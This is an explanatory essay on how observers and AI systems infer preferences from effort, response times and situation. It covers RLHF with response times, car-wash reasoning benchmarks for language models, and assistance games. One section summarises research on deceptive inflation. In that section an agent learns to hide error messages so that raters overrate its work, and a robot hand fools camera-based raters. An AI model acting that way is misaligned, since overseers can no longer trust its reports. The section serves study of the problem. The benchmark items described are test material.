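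Children could also set up a choice that would reveal a puppet's ability. When they had to find out whether a puppet could climb, 14 of 16 put its favourite treat on the tall box. If the favourite had been on the low box, the puppet would have had no reason to climb, so its choice would not have shown whether it could. An assistant could similarly find out whether a user is unable to do something or just not interested by offering an option the user would accept in only one of those cases.

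Children also consider effort when judging who is nice. *Not So Innocent* reports that toddlers preferred whichever of two characters achieved a goal with less time and effort. When both characters refused to help, the toddlers still preferred the more competent one but judged the less competent one to be nicer.

A simple calculation shows why this makes sense. Suppose an observer thinks the value a person places on helping is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, with an average of 5. The person helps only if that value is greater than the effort required, measured on the same scale. The table shows the observer's average estimate after seeing whether the person helps.

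| What the person does | Helping costs them 1 | Helping costs them 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Refuses | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Refusing an easy request is very strong evidence that a person doesn't care, but agreeing to one is hardly any evidence that they do. This fits Weiner and Kukla's finding of leniency towards pupils of low ability.

Effort also matters when someone does harm out of ignorance. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* (Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz, 2024) describes a woman who parks in a space without checking the sign. The space is reserved for people with disabilities, and a man misses his therapy session because he can't park. Most people would hold her responsible if she only had to glance at the sign. They might be more forgiving if she would have had to wait a long time for the attendant to find out.

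To test this, Kovacevic and colleagues varied how much effort a character would have needed to discover the consequences of an action. When discovering them took a lot of effort, the odds that participants gave a lower responsibility rating were 1.92 times as high. In another study, the more a character seemed to have cared about finding out, the less responsible participants rated that character, with a strong correlation of −0.68. People therefore seem to treat a skipped check as evidence of how much someone cares about others, and as weaker evidence if the check was difficult.

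Kovacevic and colleagues measured responsibility, which is not quite the same as blame. They note that in an earlier study difficulty did not excuse people who failed to inform themselves, and that a related study asked about culpability rather than responsibility. People may accept that Rose was less responsible because checking was hard and still think she should have parked elsewhere.

### Inferring how long someone thought

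The difficulty of a decision for the person making it is much harder to observe than the height of a wall. To judge this difficulty, people rely heavily on the time taken, as in Székely and Michael's captcha experiment. Another approach is to estimate from the decision itself how much thinking would have produced it.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) do this for someone whose goals are also unknown, in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. In their example, a person in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, and heads for the orange star when both are easy to find. In another maze, where the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, they go to the blue star instead. No set of rewards can explain both choices if the person always plans perfectly. Boltzmann rationality does not explain them either, because it makes errors depend on how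 good each action is, not on how hard the best one is to find.

Jacob and colleagues assume instead that the person plans sensibly but stops after a certain number of steps, which they call the inference budget. Their program estimates the person's rewards and budget together:

P(action) = Σ P(budget | person) × P(action | rewards, budget)

The sum runs over possible budgets. Testing every budget separately would take a long time, so Jacob and colleagues use planning methods that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. Such a method produces the plans for one to nineteen steps on its way to a twenty-step plan, so the program can test all twenty budgets in the time it takes to test the largest.

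They tested the method on routes through mazes, descriptions of colours and games of chess. In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. Calling the target colour "purple" works if the other two are green, but not if one of them is a more typical purple. A speaker who considers how the listener will interpret the word might call the target "blue" instead. The budget in this game is the number of rounds of such reasoning. The table compares the method's predictions with those of a Boltzmann model for mazes and colours, and with those of a method that varies how much players trust their first impression of a move for chess.

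| Task | What the program predicted | Inference budgets | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated travellers | Next step | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | Colour the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Colour the speaker meant | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | Next move | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The only large gain is in the mazes, where Jacob and colleagues generated the travellers' behaviour with the same planning method their program assumed. On data from people, the gains are tiny or absent. More interestingly, the estimated budgets in chess rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. In the colour game, the least successful players seemed to describe colours literally, while better players sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them.

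A budget is not quite a measure of effort, however. A grandmaster may see in a second what takes a club player ten minutes, so a larger budget can reflect greater skill rather than harder thinking. The experiments also give little support to the idea that knowing someone's budget reveals what they want. Everyone in the chess data was assumed to want to win. In the mazes, the program recovered the travellers' budgets almost perfectly but still mispredicted more than half of their steps, which Jacob and colleagues put down to errors in the estimated rewards. (The travellers also chose their steps partly at random.)

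An estimate of someone's budget could still help an assistant decide what kind of help to offer. If a man takes the long way to the station because he likes the canal, he needs no help. If he takes it because he hasn't worked out that there is a shortcut, telling him at the start of the walk would save him ten minutes.

### What hesitation adds to a choice

An observer who can time a person's decision can use that time to judge how strong the preference is. People usually choose quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches the barrier for one of them, and then chooses that option.

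The model has two main quantities. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the evidence builds up, and it equals the difference in reward between the options. The barrier, a, is the amount of evidence the person needs before choosing, so it is higher for cautious people. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas that follow from these assumptions:

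P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

Average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the one for a Boltzmann-rational choice between two cafés, with 2a as the error parameter. The second adds information that the choice does not contain. The table shows the predictions of both formulas for a barrier of 1 and noise of standard size.

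| Drift (strength of preference) | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the drift doubles from 2 to 4, the choice changes in fewer than two cases in a hundred, but the decision takes about half as long. Decision time is therefore most useful when choices are nearly always the same. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip most of the products it recommends. The skips look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping a lamp is probably closer to buying it than one who skips it at once.

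Response times can also distinguish a strong preference from a careful choice, which choices alone cannot do. Suppose one person has a barrier of 1 and a drift of 1, while another, who is more cautious and cares half as much, has a barrier of 2 and a drift of 0.5. If the evidence is equally noisy for both, each chooses the better option 88 per cent of the time, but the second person takes an average of 3.05 units of time, four times as long as the first.

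It also assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. Someone who systematically picked the worse option would take just as long as someone with the opposite preference who picked the better one. Response times therefore don't help solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of distinguishing a person's values from their exact opposite.

### Training AI systems with response times

In RLHF, raters usually say which of two answers they prefer but not by how much. Researchers have recently tried to infer the strength of the preference from how long raters take to choose. Sawarni and colleagues count choosing the first answer as 1 and the second as −1, and use the fact that, with a barrier of 1, the average choice divided by the average time equals the strength of the preference, or drift. With a drift of 2, for example, the average choice is 0.96 and the average time is 0.48, which gives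 2.

They built this relation into a training method for reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. They designed it so that small errors in the estimated times have very little effect on the estimated rewards. In theory, when rewards are a weighted sum of an option's features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if the method uses choices alone, but much more slowly if it also uses response times. Sawarni and colleagues also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images generated from text descriptions. It estimated the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, and a system that used these estimates to pick images made less serious mistakes. But both the choices and the times came from a drift-diffusion simulation, so the test could not show whether real people's times would help.

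*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested both simulated and real response times. Its method only ranks one person's decisions from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to find larger differences in the faster ones, without assuming a particular formula. On simulated data, it needed 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons as a standard model trained on choices to perform equally well.

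Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength with real raters in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers from language models. They suggest this may be because the raters also had to rate aspects of each answer and justify their choices, which added to the recorded time. Agreement between raters worked much better. When the method treated comparisons on which raters agreed as stronger preferences, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. It also matched the standard model's score with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons.

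Response times may be more useful for combining the preferences of different people. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters mildly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.5, and the other 30 strongly prefer answer B, with a drift of 2. Under the model, about 52 per cent of choices will favour A, even though the average preference favours B. A system trained on the choices would learn to produce A. Response times could correct this, because the people who prefer B choose faster.

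Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that the average preference can be recovered in this way even if the raters are anonymous and each makes only one choice. They tested the method on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one up to a year later. With 5,000 decisions, its estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the average of the participants' separately estimated preferences, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The standard method levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994. The improvement was small because the standard method was already very close.

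*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related theoretical result about reward models that adjust to a new kind of person from a few examples. When people are unlike those in the training data, their choices alone can't guarantee that the model adjusts correctly, but adding response times removes this obstacle. The result also assumes that people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

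It is hard to test whether any of this works for chatbots because, according to Echenique and colleagues, standard datasets of preferences between AI answers do not record response times. Companies could easily record them. But MultiPref, which does include them, suggests that times from a long and complicated rating task may not mean much.

### When effort misleads

Raters spend much of their time on a comparison reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took about 419 seconds to choose the better of two long answers to a difficult question. The researchers left out unusually long times to reduce the effect of breaks and distractions. If a system counts reading time as hesitation, it will underestimate the strength of preferences. In the model with a barrier of 1 and a drift of 1, adding 0.5 units of reading time to every decision would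 lower the estimated preference from 1 to 0.6. A system could subtract reading time if it were constant, but it varies with the text.

A quick answer can also mislead, because the rater may not have read carefully. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes collecting preferences from ordinary users of language models, suggests that these users may pay less attention when answers are long and detailed. In the drift-diffusion model, a hurried rater has a low barrier. With a barrier of 0.5 and a drift of 1, they choose the better answer only 73 per cent of the time and take 0.23 units of time. A system that assumes a barrier of 1 will estimate their preference as 2, twice its real strength. Echenique and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this error because it assumes that everyone has the same barrier.

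Comparing each person's response times only with their own, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, corrects for people who are always hurried or always slow, but not for a phone call in the middle of a comparison or tiredness at the end of a shift. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests using eye-tracking to detect when attention wanders, but many users would object to a chatbot that tracked their eye movements.

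Effort that a person has already spent can also mislead an observer about what they want. The naive utility calculus compares a reward with the cost the person expected when they chose. If a closed bridge unexpectedly raises the cost of walking to café A to 12, the walk doesn't show that A was worth 12 to them. People also tend to persist with something because of what they have already put into it, which economists call the sunk-cost effect. Suppose a man has spent an evening trying to get a spreadsheet macro to work and asks an assistant for another fix. He may only want the totals by Monday, in which case a ready-made template would serve him better. The assistant could miss this if it took his effort as proof that he badly wants the macro.

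Differences in ability cause the most systematic errors. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair needs 9 units of effort to reach café A and 1 to reach café B. A is worth 7 units more to her than B, but it takes 8 more units of effort to reach, so she goes to B. A system that assumes reaching A takes her the usual 5 units will conclude that A is worth at most 4 units more to her. It will underestimate how much she wants things that are unusually hard for her to get, and overestimate how much other people want the same things if they can get them easily. More observations of the same kind won't correct this, because the mistake is in the assumed effort.

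### Whether language models judge effort as people do

A language model can take a person's effort into account only if it recognises that effort. Few studies test directly whether models do, and most related studies test something slightly different. The clearest evidence so far is Xiang and colleagues' finding that three language models gave less weight to effort than people do.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings without knowing that workers are inside one of them. A platoon leader who does know chooses that building, and the workers are injured. The model rates each person's responsibility as high, medium, low or absent. The models' answers partly matched those of two psychology experts, and larger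 models matched them better.

Yu and colleagues also looked inside some of the models for five factors that affect human judgments: whether a person acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. They detected some of these factors in the networks' internal activity. Strengthening or weakening that activity changed the models' judgments in the direction that psychological theory predicts. This is good evidence that the models implicitly represent some of the factors people consider when they assign blame.

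Of the five factors, the closest to effort is whether the person could have prevented the harm, which Yu and colleagues label only as yes or no. Someone who could have saved a stranger by shouting could therefore get the same label as someone who would have had to break an arm to do it, although Kovacevic and colleagues' results suggest that people would judge them differently.

*Talent or Luck?* (2025) does include effort. It asks models to explain why someone won a mathematics competition or failed to qualify for one. The possible explanations for winning are months of practice, a natural gift, easy questions and luck, the four causes on Heider's list. The prompt also describes who the person is, so researchers can check whether models explain the same result differently for different kinds of people. But because it gives no evidence of how hard the person worked, researchers can use the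 answers to detect a model's prejudices about effort, but not to test whether it can judge effort from what someone does.

The experiments with children would make better tests. *AGENT* (2021) turned several infant experiments, including one on the trade-off between effort and reward, into short animations for testing machine-learning models. The Cookie Monster experiment would be easy to adapt for a language model, because a written story can keep two people's behaviour the same and change only how much effort the task would take each of them. For example, two customers abandon a form for claiming a £40 refund. One has told the assistant that she uses a screen reader and that forms like this take her an hour, while the other could finish in two minutes. If the assistant concludes that both have equally little interest in the money, it has not accounted for the difference in effort.

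## Reading a choice in its situation

A woman might take a £60 taxi to the airport instead of a £12 train for reasons other than comfort. She may have a cello that the railway won't carry, the train drivers may be on strike, or she may be new to the city and not know that the line exists. An observer who doesn't know her situation could wrongly conclude that comfort is worth at least £48 to her.

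The cello is a constraint, a fact that stops an action from achieving her goal. The strike reduces her options, the actions open to her. Her not knowing about the line concerns her information, what she could see or know when she chose. The right help depends on which of these explains her choice. Telling her about the train would save her £48 next time if she had never heard of it, but it wouldn't help if the cello was the reason.

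Each part affects the Boltzmann formula differently. Constraints change Q, the reward she can expect from an action. Options determine which actions the sum in the denominator covers. Information determines whether Q should be the reward an action would really bring or the reward she believed it would bring. An observer who gets any of these wrong may explain her choice by values she doesn't have. If no trains were running, the only alternative to the taxi may have been missing her flight, and almost anyone would have paid £60 to avoid that.

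### Knowing which unstated facts matter

Nobody can list every fact about a situation, so an observer has to work out which of the unstated ones matter. In AI research, this difficulty goes back to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. If a program that reasons in formal logic knows that someone has painted a door, it can deduce the door's new colour, but not that the door is still in the same place, unless a programmer has added that painting doesn't move doors. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 such statements. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes the problem as also including a system's lack of any principled way to know which unstated facts are relevant. The system can't check them all, because there is no end to them.

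Language models avoid the original problem because they don't store facts as separate logical statements. But a question that spread on social media in February 2026 suggested that they hadn't fully solved the wider problem. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They don't mention the weather, their shoes or where the car is, and only the car's location matters. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The model has to supply this fact itself, whereas a coding agent can often find unstated requirements in the project's files.

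Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model once and then ten more times. Eleven models recommended driving on the single run, but only five did so in all ten repeats and 33 in none. The reason given for the wrong answer, walking, was usually that it saves fuel over such a short distance. Two models' reasoning for driving was no better. They said that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the repeats, one of these models made the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk.

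Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi* points out that nobody writes articles about how to get a car to the car wash, because it is obvious. That may be why models tend to overlook that the car has to be there, even though they have this information. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 under several sets of instructions, asking 20 times under each whether to walk or drive to the car wash. Without instructions, it never recommended driving at first, but it nearly always corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked.

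Jo then told the model that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, and it answered correctly 6 times out of 20. When Jo instead gave it no extra facts but instructed it to describe the situation and the task before recommending an action, it answered correctly 17 times out of 20. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the other three.

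This remedy is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with the same short instructions. When Jo placed the same steps inside the long prompt of a commercial interview coach, the model answered correctly in 0 or 6 of 20 attempts, depending on the user profile. That prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which probably made it commit to an answer before it had reasoned. One reply first recommended walking, then correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

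Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found a similar gap between knowing a fact and using it. They gave 12 models 1,145 requests that contained plenty of numbers to calculate with but depended on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and rejecting the plan in 54.8 per cent of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 per cent. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but completed the task anyway in 44.0 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the distracting task, the models could often supply the fact they had failed to use. The researchers selected requests that made models fail, so the percentages don't show how often such errors occur in everyday use.

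### When a right answer comes from caution

A model that recommends driving may have taken into account that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may favour driving whenever someone asks this kind of question. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these explanations by changing the errand. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home, so a model that takes the situation into account should now recommend walking.

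Their most detailed test varied the distance. They used seven open models, whose probabilities for each possible answer they could calculate directly, and gave every answer a score:

score = ln(P(walk) / P(drive))

Li and colleagues calculated scores at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. The coffee score should start above zero and fall as the distance grows. The car-wash score should be below zero at every distance. If the need to bring the car alone determined the choice, the car-wash score would also be the same at every distance.

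None of the models produced a flat line. Their car-wash scores fell with distance much as their coffee scores did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but were lower by a roughly constant amount. The models responded as if the need to bring the car were one consideration to weigh against the short distance, not a requirement. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
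|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Of the seven models, only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to a nearby car wash. Changing the errand from getting a coffee to washing the car shifted Qwen3-4B towards driving four times as much as it shifted GPT-OSS-120B, but Qwen3-4B favoured walking short distances so strongly that it still gave the wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B barely favoured walking even 10 metres for a coffee, so a much smaller shift was enough to make it favour driving.

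However, a model whose line slopes may still have understood the situation. A person who knows that the car must be there may still be surer about driving 10 kilometres than about driving 10 metres. Whether the score stays on the right side of zero matters more, and GPT-OSS-120B did well by that standard. At 100 metres, it favoured walking to the coffee shop and driving to the car wash. The test also did not let the models write out any reasoning before answering.

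### Scoring both versions of a question

Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday choices that can also test models that don't disclose their probabilities. Each choice comes in two versions, one with a hidden constraint and one in which a small edit removes it. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one a person can carry easily. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better action for each version and the edit reversed their answer.

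Each model answered every version seven times. Li and colleagues measured how often it made the constrained choice, which is the one the constraint would require, and calculated its selectivity:

selectivity = P(constrained choice | constraint applies) − P(constrained choice | constraint removed)

A model that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always recommends walking, because neither responds to the constraint. The table gives the results for people and four of the ten models.

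| | Constrained choice when the constraint applies | Constrained choice when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

GPT-5.4 made the constrained choice 92 per cent of the time when a constraint applied, which would look good in a test that only included such questions. But it also made that choice 31 per cent of the time when nothing required it, so its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, was only 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it came fourth in selectivity because it often acted on constraints that didn't apply. All ten models did this more often than they missed a real constraint.

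The models missed constraints most often in situations like the car wash, where something has to be at the destination. On average, they chose correctly in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4's score for these cases was only 47 per cent. When someone needed new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models, on average, recommended driving in fewer than half of their answers.

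Scoring both versions also makes some apparent remedies look much less effective. On an earlier and less carefully matched set of questions, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of questions it always got right from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered the model's selectivity by 0.04. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, also by 0.04. Task descriptions may likewise be less effective than Jo's results suggest, because Jo never asked about an errand that didn't require the car.

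The CORE-100 results date from July 2026, and there is little evidence on newer models. When the AI company Opper informally tested the car wash question, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 recommended driving, while GPT-5.5 recommended walking. But models trained since February may have learned the answer from the internet, and a single question without its counterpart cannot measure selectivity. Wu and colleagues' test has a similar limitation, because every request in it contains a trap.

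CORE-100 tests only advice, but interpreting other people's choices through inverse planning relies on the same judgments. A model that predicts a sensible person would walk to the car wash may infer that a neighbour who drives there is lazy.

### People are an imperfect standard

The human selectivity of 0.867 is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep. Wunderlich describes a separate test in which 10,000 people answered the car-wash question, and only 71.5 per cent chose "drive" over "walk". Many of those who chose "walk" were probably not paying much attention, but the same may be true of people who rate AI answers for hours. A model can therefore match typical human answers and still give bad advice.

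People also make systematic mistakes about one another's situations. In an experiment published by Edward Jones and Victor Harris in 1967, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what the writers really thought of him. Some knew that the writer had not chosen which side to argue. An essay defending an assigned position is very weak evidence of its writer's opinion, yet these students still tended to think that the writers of pro-Castro essays liked him more than the writers of anti-Castro essays did. Knowing about the assignment reduced the effect but did not remove it, just as the errand lowered the language models' scores without settling the answer.

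Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for this tendency to give the situation too little weight. Language models may learn it from text in which people explain one another's behaviour, and raters may reward explanations that make the same error. Developers could partly avoid this by privately asking the essay writers what they think of Castro, then scoring the model on how well it predicts those answers rather than the readers' guesses.

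### Combining people in different circumstances

A person's situation also affects how they rate AI answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model.

In their main example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' comparisons of answers. Most of the customers come from high-income families and have other ways to pay for college, so they prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most customers but badly harms those who need the money. The comparisons show which answers customers preferred, but not whether they had other ways to pay for college.

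Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer. The table applies this rule to three answers, using invented values for a group of customers, 80 per cent of whom have high incomes.

| Answer | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Borda count |
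|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |
| Advice on essays | 3 | 3 | 3 | 90% |
| Dates of campus tours | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40% |

Everyone prefers the essay advice to the tour dates, and 80 per cent prefer it to the grant information, so its Borda count is 90 per cent, the average of the two. The grant information has the highest average value but comes last, because a low-income student's urgent need counts for no more than a high-income student's mild preference.

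The Borda count can also rank one answer first when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda count is 60 per cent. Answer B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so its Borda count is 70 per cent and the reward model ranks it first. If the developers had never included C, A would have won. The choice of which answers to compare can therefore change which one the reward model ranks first, even if no rater's opinion changes.

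The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers, so real training will follow the rule only approximately. Hidden context is fairly harmless when it affects all answers in the same random way, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. It does more harm when a circumstance such as income matters greatly for some answers and hardly at all for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Response times might supply some information about how strongly people feel.

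They propose training reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects how people judge the answer. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't include which criterion was used. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent when it was trained on the harmlessness data alone. Training on both together reduced this to 53 per cent, which correctly indicated that the data lacked something that affected the judgments.

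The researchers then ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range, so that an answer had to be acceptable by both standards. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts, compared with 13.4 per cent for the best version of the cautious method. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

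The same caution would not help the low-income students. The grant information has little value to most customers, so a score near the bottom of its range would still rank it last. A college assistant would do better to ask each student whether they need help with the fees. It could then use this hidden context as an input and give different answers to students in different circumstances.

### When raters see only part of what happened

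RLHF normally assumes that raters know what they are rating. But an AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show the user only a short summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people rate behaviour they can only partly see.

In one example, an agent can try to install a program, and a rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the program, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error. The values in the table are invented, and the table assumes the rater considers these two explanations equally likely.

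| What happens | True value | What the log contains | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds | 10 | A success message | 10 |
| It fails and the agent shows the error | −5 | An error message | −5 |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | −6 | Nothing | −3 |
| The agent never tries | 0 | Nothing | −3 |

Suppose half of all attempts fail. An agent that shows its errors achieves an average value of 2.5, and the rater's estimates also average 2.5. An agent that hides them achieves an average of only 2, but the rater's estimates average 3.5. RLHF trains the agent to maximise the estimates, so it learns to hide errors.

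In this example, the agent stops benefiting from hiding errors only if the rater thinks there is more than a five in six chance that an empty log means a hidden failure. But suppose another program installs without printing any message, and a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent may then learn to produce a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want, just to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

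They call these failures deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate the results more than they would under the best possible behaviour, and overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real value so that raters underestimate the results less. They proved that, when what raters see depends only on what happened, a system that learns the wrong behaviour because of their limited view must show at least one of these failures. "Deceptive" describes the effect on raters. The agent needn't intend to mislead them, because training rewards whatever looks good in the log.

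### Modelling what raters believe

Raters have rewarded the wrong behaviour in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good ratings. Lang and Forré propose treating such ratings as judgments of what the raters believed had happened. A good rating would then teach the robot that people want it to grasp the ball rather than hold its hand in front of the camera.

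Lang and colleagues had already tried a version of this idea in simulations, where they gave the training method an exact description of the rater's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any of four cases, while the version that took beliefs into account found it in three, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the ratings couldn't show how much the rater would mind the suppression.

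That version described beliefs as probabilities over everything that might have happened, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic for people. They describe beliefs instead as a list of features, such as whether a piece of code works or contains a security flaw:

rating = Σ (how strongly the rater believes a feature is present) × (value of that feature)

Suppose a rater gives a working program 3 points without noticing that it has a security flaw, then gives another working program −7 points after spotting a similar flaw. A system with a record of what the rater noticed can infer that working code is worth 3 points and a flaw −10, so the first program also deserved −7. If the rater had never noticed a flaw in any program, the ratings would fit any value for flaws, even a positive one. The system can therefore learn the value of a flaw even when raters miss some, provided they notice others.

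Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to find out what raters notice, because the models' internal representations may already include the features people care about. The model of the rater doesn't have to be exact if it can represent everything that matters to the rater's judgments and the ratings leave no ambiguity. The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré did not test it on real raters. It could fail if the system is wrong about what a rater noticed. For example, if the system assumes the rater saw the flaw in the first program, it will treat the 3 points as approval of flawed code, which is the mistake ordinary RLHF makes.

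Developers can also reduce the need to guess by showing raters more of what the system did. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on everything the system did. They also suggest letting raters question the system about its actions, although raters would need a way to tell whether its answers were true.

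## Systems that model the person they help

An assistant that models a person still needs a rule for acting on that model. One simple rule is to infer the person's reward function from their behaviour and then maximise it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in this plan. The first is that the robot adopts the person's wants as its own, so one that watches people in the morning will want coffee for itself. Developers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of getting people what they want. The second flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as though nobody were learning from them. A robot learns less from someone who makes coffee quickly and silently than from someone who explains each step, points out the spare coffee and lets the robot try.

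### A game with one hidden goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described helping as a game between two cooperating players, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states S that the world can be in
- a set of actions A_H for the person and another set, A_R, for the assistant
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state after the players act
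- a set Θ of possible goals, including the actual goal θ, which only the person can see
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- starting probabilities P₀ for the state and the goal, and a discount factor γ for later rewards

The assistant earns a high reward only by serving a goal it can't see, so it has a reason to learn what the goal is. Each time the person acts, the assistant updates b(θ), the probability it gives to each possible goal:

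new b(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ) × b(θ)

This is inverse planning with θ as the goal, and the first term on the right is the human model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant can play its part in the best joint strategy using only the current state and its belief about θ. Finding that strategy then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem for a single planner with incomplete information. This is far easier than the general two-player problem but can still be very hard.

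The person also has a reason to teach. In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

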